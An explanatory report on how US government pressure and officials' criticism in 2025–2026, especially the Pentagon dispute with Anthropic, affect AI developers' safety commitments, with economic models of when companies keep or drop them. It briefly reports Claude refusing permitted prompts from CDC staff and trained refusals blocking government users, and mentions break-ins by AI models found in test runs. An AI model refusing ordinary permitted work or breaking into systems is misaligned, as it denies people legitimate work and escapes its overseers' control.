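# How government pressure and public criticism affect AI developers' safety commitments

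## AI companies' safety commitments and the government's means of influence

Frontier AI developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Their safety commitments are public promises about how they will test, secure, restrict, release or pause their models. Many of these promises go further than any law requires, and a company can often withdraw a promise it made voluntarily. Governments can press developers to weaken, keep or strengthen their promises because they buy from them, write rules for them and can shut them out of markets.

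American officials have pressed AI developers both to make safety commitments and to drop them. In 2023 the Biden White House asked developers for commitments on testing and security. In 2026 the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon, which the administration has called the Department of War since September 2025) demanded that Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, give up its last two limits on military use, and blacklisted the company when it refused. How much officials can achieve through such pressure depends partly on the form of the commitment, which affects who can enforce it and who can change it.

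### Three forms of commitment

Developers have the most direct control over the commitments they make in their own safety policies. Anthropic published the first such policy, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023 to set out which safeguards it would apply as its models grew more capable. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that keep the risk acceptable. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the chief executive and a designated member of staff propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body whose trustees elect most of the directors. The company must publish the new text by the day it takes effect, with a record of what changed. It also promises a roughly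 annual outside review, though the reviewers check whether Anthropic followed its procedures, not whether its models are safe. The policy gives no outsider the power to enforce these commitments. Anthropic had revised the policy eight times by July 2026, including five times that year.

Legal requirements have begun to overlap with AI companies' voluntary safety commitments. California, New York and the European Union now require frontier developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risk, as Anthropic (2026) noted when it announced version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. A company's board cannot repeal these requirements, but Anthropic meets them through separate documents, so the Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary.

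Usage restrictions differ in that they bind the customer. They are terms in a contract or usage policy that forbid certain uses of a model. Anthropic's terms for Pentagon work, for example, prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a system picks a target and fires by itself. The supplier has to enforce such terms, and can do so by going to court or ceasing to supply the model. This offers little protection on military systems. Ruling in Anthropic's suit against the Pentagon, Judge Rita Lin found in the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) that the limit was "purely contractual", since Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing it and could not see directly how the Pentagon used Claude.

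A company can change such a term alone if it is part of the company's general usage policy. Hindustan Times' *What did Anthropic say about abusing Claude AI?* describes revisions that Anthropic made to its policy with effect from 12 November 2026, including a ban on sustained cruelty towards its models. Changing a term in a negotiated contract requires both parties' agreement, and a large customer can decline to sign.

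People often confuse usage restrictions with refusals that a developer trains into the model. A customer can breach a contract term and keep working, but a trained refusal stops the work. In 2025, the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, until Anthropic and its partners worked on a fix. The difference matters to the government's case. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), a D.C. Circuit ruling in a parallel suit, the majority relied heavily on the restrictions inside the model, which had more than once kept Claude from doing what government users asked.

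The remaining form of commitment is a promise to a government. In July 2023, seven companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, such as testing models for dangerous abilities and protecting model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) from theft. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, point out that the arrangement had no penalties and no system for monitoring compliance. A signatory could therefore stop complying without telling anyone.

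The White House also changed which models the commitments covered. The July text applied to models more powerful than any then on release. The September version applied to models more powerful than the signing company's own best, which brought in firms far from the frontier. The commitments were to last until regulation on the same subjects came into force. The next administration rescinded President Biden's executive order on AI but left the commitments in place, with no one in particular responsible for them. Several leading companies have since signed an agreement with President Trump to police their own models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

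### The government's roles and its means of pressure

The government can influence an AI developer as a customer, a regulator, a security authority and a public critic. It is a large customer, but a big developer can survive without its business. American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. As a regulator, the government can make voluntary practices mandatory, although Anthropic complained in February 2026 that talk of safety had "yet to gain meaningful traction at the federal level". As a security authority, it grants clearances, excludes suppliers and controls exports. Its officials' public criticism also reaches a very large audience, including the developer's investors and other customers.

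One department can hold several of these roles at once. Pentagon counterintelligence staff gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, when both disputed usage restrictions were already in force. The head of the department later declared the company a security risk.

Six means of pressure follow from these roles. In rising order of legal force they are:

1. Criticism needs no legal authority at all. When officials use informal pressure of this sort to change a company's conduct, without a binding order, the practice is known as jawboning.
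2. Contract terms make a concession the price of a sale. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include an "all lawful uses" clause, which lets the government use a model for anything the law allows, with no further limits from the supplier.
3. Contract cancellation takes the revenue away. Judge Lin, who ruled against the government on most of Anthropic's claims, accepted that the Pentagon may choose whichever AI vendor it likes.
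4. A supply chain risk designation is a formal finding that a supplier endangers national security, and it lets the government exclude the supplier's products from its own systems and from contractors' work on them. The Pentagon has two such powers: Section 3252 (10 U.S.C. § 3252), which concerns sabotage or subversion by an "adversary", and the broader Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, or FASCSA (41 U.S.C. § 4713), which concerns acts by "any person".
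5. Export controls bar the supply of listed goods or technology to foreign countries or foreign nationals without permission. They reach a developer's private business as well as its government sales, and the Commerce Department used them against Anthropic in June 2026.
6. The Defense Production Act lets the president direct private production for national defence. Hegseth warned Anthropic on 24 February 2026 that the Pentagon might invoke it to obtain Claude without the restrictions.

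Each of these measures short of compulsion gives a developer more to lose by refusing, while the Defense Production Act would remove the option to refuse. The measures are ordered by legal force, which may not match the commercial damage they do. For example, a hostile remark by an official that frightens off private customers could cost a developer more than a lost government contract.

Officials also combine these steps. On 27 February 2026 Trump attacked Anthropic on social media as a "radical left, woke company", and in the same post ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. Agencies began to comply that day. About an hour later, Hegseth posted that all military contractors were barred from any commercial activity with Anthropic, including business unrelated to defence. Judge Lin eventually held that Hegseth had no statutory authority for so broad a ban. A measure can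 therefore have much of its effect before a court rules on whether it is lawful.

Threats can also contradict each other. Judge Lin recounted that in a single meeting, Hegseth told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" or be either shut out as a supply chain risk or forced to supply the government as a company essential to national security. She took the contradiction as a sign that the government did not really fear sabotage. The appeals judges, who were applying FASCSA, thought the department had reasonable doubts about whether Claude would perform as needed in an operation.

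Both rulings are in effect. According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, published in the autumn of 2026, a permanent injunction still blocked the Section 3252 designation, but the Pentagon could still exclude Anthropic under the broader law, FASCSA. Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the FASCSA case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thought a rehearing was likely.

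### Loosening and tightening

When the government presses a developer to loosen a commitment, it asks the developer to promise less or to exempt a customer from an existing commitment. The "all lawful uses" demand is the clearest example. When it presses for tighter commitments, it asks for more testing, stronger security or a slower release, as the White House did in 2023. The government can use several of its tools for either purpose. A buyer can add a safety test to a contract as easily as it can remove a restriction, and the June 2026 export controls accompanied demands for stricter safeguards.

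Both sides argued that safety supported their position. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to run lethal weapons by itself, and that surveillance law had not caught up with what AI makes possible. The Pentagon argued that the restriction itself was dangerous, because a model that might fail to perform during an operation puts troops at risk. It also argued that decisions about lawful military action belong to elected leaders and their appointees.

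The direction of the government's demand also has to be distinguished from the company's response. Anthropic refused the Pentagon on two points, but in the talks that began in the autumn of 2025 it also agreed to drop most of its other usage restrictions. It is usually described as having refused, which suggests that the pressure failed, but across all the terms it conceded a good deal, at least as an offer in a negotiation that never closed.

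### Why it is hard to show that pressure caused a change

On 24 February 2026, the day Hegseth delivered his ultimatum, Anthropic published version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which dropped the company's unconditional pledge to pause development if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities. Judging by the dates alone, Anthropic appears to have given way.

That reading is doubtful because the Pentagon wanted the limits on surveillance and weapons removed, and those were in the usage terms, which the rewrite didn't change. Anthropic said it made the change partly because its tests could no longer show clearly whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. It also said that one company might be unable to build some of the safeguards planned for future models without help from others, including governments, and that the political climate had turned against regulation. Semafor's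 *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that an executive also cited competition, telling TIME that it made little sense to "make unilateral commitments" while "competitors are blazing ahead".

The company's explanation included rivals, costs and new evidence. It also included the general climate set by the government, but not a government threat. Officials who decline to regulate can weaken a safety promise without asking a company to break it, because the company's rivals don't have to take the same precautions.

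A company's stated reasons are also weak evidence. A developer that had yielded to a threat might not want to say so, and one that had acted for commercial reasons might prefer to blame politics. Developers may also copy one another. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), raises the concern that other developers would use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own policies. If one did, an observer would have to work out whether it was responding to officials or to Anthropic.

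It is also hard to tell why a company tightens its commitments. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei said that no particular incident had prompted the delay and that the aim was "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety", according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. But KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* listed break-ins by models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google, all disclosed between July and September. Anthropic found its own, at three organisations, after reviewing 141,000 test runs. The company had also signed the self-policing agreement with Trump, and it had been publicly traded for eleven days. Its shares rose by almost 16 per cent on the day of the announcement. The break-ins, the agreement and pressure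 from shareholders might each have contributed to the delay, but the dates don't show which did.

To judge whether pressure changed a company's conduct, an observer would need to know what the company would have done without it. Wang and colleagues faced this problem with the 2023 commitments. Even where a company's conduct matched its promise, they often could not tell from the public record whether the promise had changed anything, so they recommended that signatories report what they did differently as a result. Without such reports, the better evidence comes from private correspondence disclosed in lawsuits, or from comparing companies that responded differently to the same demand.

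### Chronology, 2023–2026

- July 2023: Seven companies make voluntary safety commitments to the White House.
- September 2023: Anthropic publishes its first Responsible Scaling Policy.
- July 2025: The Pentagon awards Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million.
- 9 January 2026: Hegseth orders "any lawful use" terms into Pentagon AI contracts.
- 24 February 2026: Anthropic drops its unconditional pause pledge; Hegseth gives it three days to accept "all lawful uses".
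- 27 February–4 March 2026: Trump orders agencies to stop using Claude; Hegseth designates Anthropic a supply chain risk.
- June 2026: The Commerce Department uses export controls against Anthropic.
- 27 August 2026: Judge Lin rules that the government unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech.
- 25 September 2026: The D.C. Circuit upholds Anthropic's exclusion under FASCSA.
- 30 November 2026: Anthropic postpones training its next model until January.

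## Economic theory on why a company keeps or drops a commitment under pressure

Economists have studied for decades why companies make promises that no law requires, and when they drop them. Most of this work is about pollution, pricing or wage talks rather than AI. It can't show why a particular developer changed a policy, but it does suggest what a self-interested company would do and which facts would change its decision.

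### Self-restraint to forestall a law

A company may restrain itself because it expects a law that would restrain it more. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) makes this argument about corporate environmentalism. Consumers who want a law have to pay to organise and lobby for it, so they will only do so if the law would improve enough on what companies already do. Companies can therefore prevent the campaign by doing part of what the law would require. Data on toxic chemicals supported the idea, as companies cut their releases more where the threat of regulation, measured by membership of conservation groups, had grown.

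How much companies must do voluntarily to prevent a campaign for a strict law depends on how likely the campaign is to succeed. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the law would be worth 10 to the public and the campaign would cost 4. If the campaign is sure to succeed, companies have to offer voluntary measures worth 6, because the law would then add only 4, which just covers the cost. If the campaign has a 50 per cent chance, measures worth 2 are enough, since half of the remaining 8 is 4. At 40 per cent, companies need not do anything, even though the campaign would still have a fair chance of succeeding.

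Officials who oppose regulation lower that chance, so the model predicts weaker commitments even at companies they never approach.

*Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (Lyon and Maxwell, 2000) models a regulator who would like to tax pollution but may fail to get the tax through Congress. If the tax fails, the threat is gone, but the regulator can still offer a voluntary agreement, which works as a small subsidy to companies that take part. The paper's main example is President Clinton's 1993 energy tax. Industry lobbying defeated it, and the administration turned to voluntary programmes. Johnson & Johnson joined several, chiefly for benefits such as free software and technical advice. None of the environmental officials interviewed for the paper mentioned a regulatory threat as important to such programmes, which the officials used where they had no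 authority to require anything.

In this theory, companies may keep voluntary commitments after the threat of a law is gone, but mainly where the commitments cost little to keep or the government gives something in return. The White House commitments of 2023 carried no penalties, and Wang and colleagues could document an average of only 53 per cent compliance from what companies had published.

Two things limit the prediction for AI. Federal opposition doesn't remove the threat of regulation, because the state and European laws still apply and a later Congress might pass a federal law. Companies also have other reasons for restraint. Innes and Sam (2008) listed several for pollution, including avoiding boycotts and future liability, and encouraging tighter standards that would raise rivals' costs. Each has a plausible counterpart in AI that doesn't depend entirely on what the current administration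 wants.

### A decision rule for one company

In these models the officials want more restraint than they can get. In 2026 the Pentagon wanted less, and was prepared to punish a supplier that held on to its restrictions. A company in that position has to compare what the restriction is worth with what refusal would cost. In its simplest form, it keeps the restriction if

V > C + (p × q × F)

where V is the value of the restriction to the company through its other customers, its staff and its reputation, C is the contract it would lose, and F is the further penalty. The penalty counts only in proportion to the chance that officials impose it (p) and that it survives in court (q).

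The table below applies the rule to a $200 million contract, the maximum value of Anthropic's Pentagon award. All the other figures are invented. Counting the full $200 million as a loss overstates the cost of refusing, because the company might not receive the full amount and would spend some of what it received on doing the work.

| $ million | Penalty confined to government work | Penalty reaching private business |
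|---|---|---|
| Value of the restriction (V) | 300 | 300 |
| Lost contract (C) | 200 | 200 |
| Penalty if imposed and upheld (F) | 40 | 2,000 |
| Chance imposed × chance upheld | 0.5 × 0.5 | 0.5 × 0.5 |
| Expected penalty | 10 | 500 |
| Total expected cost of refusing | 210 | 700 |
| Decision | Keep | Drop |

The contract is the same size in both columns, but the company gives way in the second because officials can also damage unrelated business. With $2 billion at stake, it should give way once the combined chance of the penalty passes 5 per cent. According to the Internet Governance Project (2026), the Pentagon's ultimatum threatened both the contract and, through a supply chain risk designation, business beyond it.

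The rule overstates how much a court victory protects a company, because it leaves out any losses from a penalty that a judge later strikes down. Suppose customers worth $600 million leave before the ruling and never come back. If the chance of the penalty is 50 per cent, the expected loss is $300 million. Adding the lost contract brings the total to $500 million, so a company that values its restriction at $300 million should drop it even if it is certain to win in court.

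American law firms faced a similar problem in 2025, when President Trump issued executive orders against several of them. Judges appointed by presidents of both parties ruled against the orders. But *Executive Overreach and the Rule of Law in Trump II*, a Stanford Law Review symposium, noted that the president could target more firms at any moment, and that this uncertainty was itself a problem. A court ruling against one order may not change what other firms expect.

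V is the hardest term to estimate. It depends partly on staff, since engineers who object can leave or organise. According to Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026), companies may have feared a repeat of 2018, when Google left Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, after a damaging internal fight. Fortune (2026) reported that by March 2026 nearly 900 employees of Google and OpenAI had signed a letter urging their leaders to refuse the uses Anthropic had refused, and that OpenAI's head of hardware and robotics had left over the controversy. But signatures are a poor measure of what staff will do. In May, Fortune (2026) compared the 2018 and 2026 episodes and judged that employees now had less power over such contracts.

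A company that gets its restriction into a contract will face the same calculation again when deciding whether to enforce it. A Council on Foreign Relations commentary noted OpenAI's statement that it could terminate its Pentagon contract if the government broke the terms. By terminating, OpenAI would lose the revenue and perhaps incur the penalty, just as it would have by refusing to sign. If those costs were too high before signing, they are unlikely to be lower once the customer depends on the product.

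### When rivals face the same demand

The theory so far covers a company deciding alone. A government that buys from several developers can play them off against each other, because if one refuses its terms, another can accept them and win the business.

Suppose two developers compete for $200 million of work and the buyer demands that both drop a usage restriction. If both refuse, the buyer gives in and splits the work between them. If only one accepts, it gets all the work and the other incurs a $50 million penalty. Accepting costs a company $20 million in goodwill. The figures are again invented, and each cell lists Company A's result first.

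| $ million | B refuses | B accepts |
|---|---|---|
| A refuses | 100, 100 | −50, 180 |
| A accepts | 180, −50 | 80, 80 |

A does better by accepting whether B refuses (180 against 100) or accepts (80 against −50). B is in the same position, so both accept and get 80 each, although each would have got 100 if both had refused. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Knowing that the other company would also prefer that both refuse doesn't help, because each can gain by accepting while the other refuses.

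The answer changes if accepting loses a company more goodwill. If the lost goodwill is worth $120 million, a company that accepts alone gets $80 million, less than the $100 million it would get if both companies refused. But if its rival accepts, it loses $20 million by accepting and $50 million by refusing. Each company should therefore do whatever it expects the other to do. If the lost goodwill is worth more than $150 million, each should refuse regardless of what the other does.

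In the middle case, a lone refuser would get zero instead of −50 if there were no penalty. At a goodwill cost of $120 million, both companies would then refuse whatever they expected of each other. A penalty can therefore break a shared restriction by making each company afraid of being the only one to refuse.

In an open letter quoted in Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026), Google and OpenAI employees accused the Pentagon of trying to "divide each company with fear that the other will give in", and argued that this could work only while the companies didn't know each other's positions. That is right if each company would hold firm once it knew the other would. But under the payoffs in the table, a company that learns its rival will refuse has even more to gain from accepting, so the strategy could still work.

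The table also assumes that the buyer has no other suppliers. The Pentagon had made awards to four developers (Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI) (*Demonstrating Restraint*, 2026), so if two had refused together, it would still have had the other two.

In *Contracts and Externalities*, Genicot and Ray (2003) studied a buyer of this kind. They assumed that each supplier's alternatives get worse as others sign, and they ruled out coordination failures among the suppliers. Even so, the suppliers end up signing. If the buyer can approach each supplier only once, it makes good offers to an initial group and then signs the rest one at a time on much worse terms. If it can return repeatedly, the suppliers can delay it but eventually give in. This result depends on the assumption that holding out becomes less attractive as others sign. It becomes more attractive for a developer whose private customers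 value its restriction more once rivals have dropped theirs, so that developer could hold out indefinitely.

The law firms are again a useful comparison. Verdict's column *Why Coordinated Resistance by Law Firms* (2025) described a collective-action problem in which each firm had reason to settle quickly, for fear of losing business to firms that already had, although all would have been better off if none settled. *Scrappy or Strategic?* (Rapoport, 2026) concluded that the firms that settled had assumed a united front was "a pipe dream". Those firms may have underestimated the harm settling would do them. A year later, the Bloomberg Government opinion piece *Big Law Firms Who Surrendered to Trump’s Demands Ended up Losing* (2026) argued that they had lost partners and clients.

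### When a shared restriction holds

Restraint is easier to sustain when companies interact repeatedly, because they can punish each other for abandoning it. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) applies this idea to commitments to slow or pause development. In its model, two companies continuously choose how fast to advance, at a speed between zero and one, while safety research and institutions advance at a fixed speed g below one. Whenever the leading company's capabilities are ahead of safety, both companies risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

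A company's profit rises at rate α with its own capabilities and falls at the smaller rate β with its rival's. The outcome depends on the effective hazard, a single number that summarises how dangerous it is to race:

- Below (1 − g)(α − β), the companies can't sustain a safe pace.
- Between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, racing and keeping to a safe pace are both stable, and each company's best choice depends on how the other responds.
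- Above (1 − g)α, keeping to a safe pace is stable and a permanent race is not.

In one illustration, α is 2, β is 1 and g is 0.5, which puts the cutoffs at 0.5 and 1. The hazard is 0.9, so mutual restraint is possible. But a leader that slows down while its rival always races ends up about 1.5 per cent worse off than if it had raced from the start. Even that small loss makes slowing down alone a mistake for a company that cares only about profit.

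In the middle range, the companies can keep to a safe pace if each threatens to race forever should the other depart from it. The threat is weaker if a company can advance in secret. Fudenberg and Koh added a delay before rivals could see each other's internal models. With the hazard capped below the upper cutoff, the companies could keep to the safe pace only if the delay was short enough. At a high enough hazard, they could do so however long the delay.

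Governments can affect several of these terms without mentioning safety commitments. Requiring developers to disclose their internal capabilities would shorten the delay. Rewarding fast progress would raise α. If the hazard is constant, a higher α raises both cutoffs, so a danger that was once enough to restrain the companies might no longer restrain them.

The argument is weaker for usage restrictions. A disaster caused by one company's model would ruin its rival too, so both have a selfish reason to avoid it. If one company's model helps a government watch its citizens, the harm falls mostly on those citizens, and the rival may gain a customer. Suppliers also can't easily see what others have conceded in classified contracts.

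### Making an example of one company

Punishing a supplier can cost the government a useful product. It may still be worth doing if other suppliers are watching.

The standard account begins with a puzzle about a chain store that faces a possible competitor in one town after another. Starting a price war costs the chain more than letting the competitor in. In the last town, the chain has no later competitors to deter, so it won't fight, and the competitor there will enter. Everyone can foresee this, so fighting in the second-last town wouldn't deter the last competitor, and the chain won't fight there either. The same reasoning applies to each earlier town, so a threat to fight every competitor should not deter any of them.

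Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, showed that a little doubt reverses this. Suppose competitors think there is a 10 per cent chance that the chain enjoys a fight, and that each would gain as much from entering unopposed as it would lose in a price war. Even an ordinary chain will then fight early challengers, because giving in once would reveal that it doesn't enjoy fighting. Competitors know this, so none enters until the last three towns. Milgrom and Roberts similarly concluded that a company can rationally spend more on driving out a rival than it gains directly from that rival's exit.

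If officials are in the chain's position, cutting off one developer can be worth the loss because other developers then accept terms the officials prefer. Chatham House's *Anthropic’s feud with the Pentagon reveals the limits of AI governance* (2026) makes roughly this argument, describing the dispute as a sign of how far the administration would go to make technology companies "fall in line". The deterrent should fade towards the end of an official's time in office, when few negotiations remain.

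The Pentagon's stated worry that a model could fail in the middle of an operation would justify exclusion even if no other supplier were paying attention. A buyer also has ordinary reasons to want the same terms from everyone, since an exception for one supplier invites requests from the rest. The scope of the punishment is better evidence of its motive than the fact that it was imposed. Keeping a product out of military systems fits both explanations, but penalising business unconnected with those systems does little for troops and is easier to explain as a warning to other suppliers.

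A developer may have a reputation to protect as well. Kreps and Wilson found that when each side is unsure how tough the other is, both may keep fighting in the hope that the other will give up first, even though both will almost certainly lose money in the short run. So a long and costly dispute doesn't prove that either side has miscalculated.

### Public commitment as a bargaining device

Anthropic stated its limits in public, which made them harder to abandon. In *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), the economist Thomas Schelling explained why a negotiator might want to make it harder for himself to back down. His example is a buyer who would pay up to $20,000 for a house but wants it for $16,000. The buyer makes a binding bet with someone else, agreeing to forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Buying at $19,000 would then leave him $4,000 worse off instead of $1,000 better off, so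 a seller who knows about the bet can only take $16,000 or lose the sale.

A company can stake its reputation in the same way. In the decision rule, a public promise adds to V the embarrassment and lost trust that would follow from breaking it. In the second column of the earlier table, where refusal costs $700 million and the restriction is worth $300 million, the company would hold firm only if the promise put more than another $400 million at risk. Schelling noted that both the opening position and the final outcome must be known, so a promise gives a company much less protection if the terms it finally signs are secret.

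Staking a reputation on a position can fail badly when both sides do it, because if their positions are incompatible, each makes it harder for the other to back down. After Hegseth's order on "all lawful uses", an exception for Anthropic would have damaged his standing with other suppliers.

A company under pressure can reinterpret its promise. Schelling called this casuistry. A negotiator who has decided to concede looks for a reading of his original commitment under which he hasn't conceded, and a sensible opponent helps him find it. Vague promises make this easy. According to OPB's *Anthropic refuses to bend to Pentagon on AI safeguards* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested on 27 February that his company shared Anthropic's red lines. OpenAI soon announced a Pentagon deal that it said respected them. The contract's wording, rather than theory, can show whether a deal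 like that keeps a promise or reinterprets it.

Schelling also observed that some threats work only when a party can attach them to an ordinary negotiation. In tariff talks about cheese and cars, one country might threaten to raise an unrelated tariff as punishment. If the rules confine the talks to cheese and cars, the country can't make that threat during them. Legal limits on supply chain risk designations can similarly keep a government from threatening a designation in a contract dispute, if courts enforce the limits soon enough to affect the dispute.

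### What the models leave out

The founders of an AI company may refuse a use because they think it is wrong, regardless of the consequences for the company. A very large V could represent this, but the rule can predict a refusal only if someone estimates V before the company decides. Otherwise, any refusal can be explained afterwards by assuming that V was large enough. Convictions can also make cooperation between companies easier. Fudenberg and Koh assume that companies care about a disaster only because it ends their profits, and note that restraint would be easier to sustain if companies also cared about the harm to society.

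Officials have motives besides maximising social welfare, the goal Lyon and Maxwell assume a regulator has. An official may gain politically from a public fight with a company that his supporters dislike, even if his department loses a good product. He may then have no interest in a compromise that someone concerned only with buying the product would accept. Other officials may object on democratic principle to suppliers limiting how the government uses their products, and would keep objecting even if a restriction did the department no harm.

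People within a company also have different interests. Rapoport treats who inside a law firm gets to decide as a separate game from whether the firm should fight. In an AI company, sales staff who would lose a contract and researchers who would resign over the decision may give the chief executive very different estimates of V.

### Testable predictions

Four predictions follow, and the record could contradict any of them:

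1. After officials turn against regulation, costly voluntary commitments should weaken even at companies that no official has threatened. Commitments that state or European law also requires should last longer.
2. Threats to a developer's private business should win concessions that the loss of a government contract doesn't, and should often win them before a court has ruled. A developer that refuses anyway either values its restriction more than outsiders thought or isn't deciding on commercial grounds.
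3. Once one supplier accepts the government's terms, the others should follow more quickly and get less in return. This should fail if private customers reward the company that holds out.
4. Companies should make most of their concessions on terms they haven't publicised, and defend precise public promises even at the risk of a complete break. Anthropic's offer to drop most of its usage restrictions while keeping two fits this, though it may simply have cared about those two the most.

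## Public criticism of AI companies by officials, 2025–2026

Officials' criticism has no legal force, so under the decision rule above it should change a company's behavior only if it makes a later penalty more likely or drives away customers, staff or investors. It therefore matters whether the official threatened a consequence, and also whether the company then changed a safety commitment or only how it dealt with Washington.

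### The order against "woke AI"

On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order on political bias in AI models. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), names no company but describes three models. One changed the race or sex of historical figures, including the Pope and Vikings. Another refused to make images celebrating the achievements of white people but did so for other races. The third answered that a user shouldn't "misgender" someone even to stop a nuclear apocalypse. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Prevents Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025) presented the order as protection against answers that put ideology ahead of accuracy.

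The order lets federal agencies buy only large language models that follow two principles:

- **Truth-seeking:** the model must answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty.
- **Ideological neutrality:** the developer must not deliberately build partisan judgments into the model's answers, unless the user asks for those judgments or can readily see them.

Agencies must write both principles into new contracts and, where practicable, into existing ones. A supplier that breaks the principles gets a reasonable period to fix the problem. If it fails and the agency ends the contract, the supplier pays the cost of removing the model.

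These terms are milder than the order's title suggests. The order gave the White House budget office 120 days to write guidance, and required it to let suppliers meet the transparency part of the neutrality principle by disclosing documents such as the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a user's question). A developer with strong views could apparently remain eligible by publishing them. The guidance also had to allow for technical limitations and make exceptions "as appropriate" for national security systems.

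A buyer has good reason to want accurate answers, and the order says the government should hesitate to regulate how models work in the private market. Suppliers face a risk because "ideological dogmas" is vague and officials decide what counts as one. But the order doesn't mention security, the timing of releases or tests for dangerous abilities, so a developer could comply in full without changing any of its safety commitments.

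### Sacks's charge and Amodei's reply

On 13 October 2025 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, published an essay that called AI "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine". David Sacks, a venture capitalist and then the White House's chief adviser on AI, responded a day later, according to Quartz's *Tensions are brewing between Anthropic and the White House over AI regulation*. He wrote on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Pietsch (2025) reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* that Sacks also held the company "principally responsible" for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was hurting startups.

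Sacks made no threats in the post, but a company that sold to the government had reason to care what he thought. Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said that Anthropic and the administration were "extremely lined up" in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman publicly took Anthropic's side (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*).

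Amodei published his full reply, *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (2025), on 21 October. Much of it lists points of agreement with the administration. Anthropic had a Pentagon agreement, offered Claude across the federal government for $1, and had praised Trump's AI Action Plan. It had also hired from both parties and put former senior Trump officials on an advisory council. 404 Media's headline, *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke*, reflected the statement's conciliatory tone.

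Amodei responded to the charge of political bias by citing a January 2025 study by the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, which found Anthropic's main model less biased than most competitors' models. The study came out six months before the "woke AI" order, so the order can't explain the result. Amodei also reported "rapid progress" towards neutrality in two newer models. The order may have encouraged that work, but political neutrality isn't a safety commitment as this report uses the term.

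Amodei defended Anthropic's opposition to a ten-year ban on state AI laws and its support for SB 53, California's disclosure law for the largest developers.

In December, Dario Amodei met administration officials and senators from both parties in Washington, which Jones (2025) described in *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei on relationship-repair tour in DC* as an attempt to repair relations. Anthropic had also sought good relations with the administration before Sacks's post. In *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan*, it welcomed the plan's support for data centres but still asked for transparency standards and strict export controls.

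Sacks may have hoped to make Anthropic ask for less regulation, but by June 2026 Amodei was arguing that transparency laws were no longer enough and that government should regulate frontier models much as it regulates aircraft.

### How well the capture charge holds up

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry bends the rules meant to control it to its own advantage. Sacks asserted it in a short post, but others have made a fuller case. Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) observes that companies often want rules that suit them. A developer that pays for safety testing is at a disadvantage if its competitors don't. A law that makes everyone pay removes that disadvantage, and warnings about danger help build support for the law. The economist Bruce Yandle called this kind of alliance "Bootleggers and Baptists", because illegal sellers and preachers both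 gained from bans on Sunday alcohol sales. Il Foglio argues that Anthropic plays both roles.

Fixed costs strengthen the argument. Suppose, for illustration, that complying with a law costs $20 million a year. Anthropic, whose annualized revenue was $7 billion in October 2025, would spend about 0.3 per cent of its revenue on compliance, while a startup with revenue of $100 million would spend 20 per cent.

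The charge is partly accurate, since Amodei wrote in June 2026 that Anthropic had helped pass transparency laws in California, New York and Illinois. The phrase "principally responsible" is harder to defend. The Senate rejected the ban on state laws by 99 votes to 1, so support for letting states regulate AI extended well beyond one company and its allies.

The claim about startups is the weakest part. SB 53 exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million, so the startup in the example would pay nothing. Anthropic proposed an early version of that exemption.

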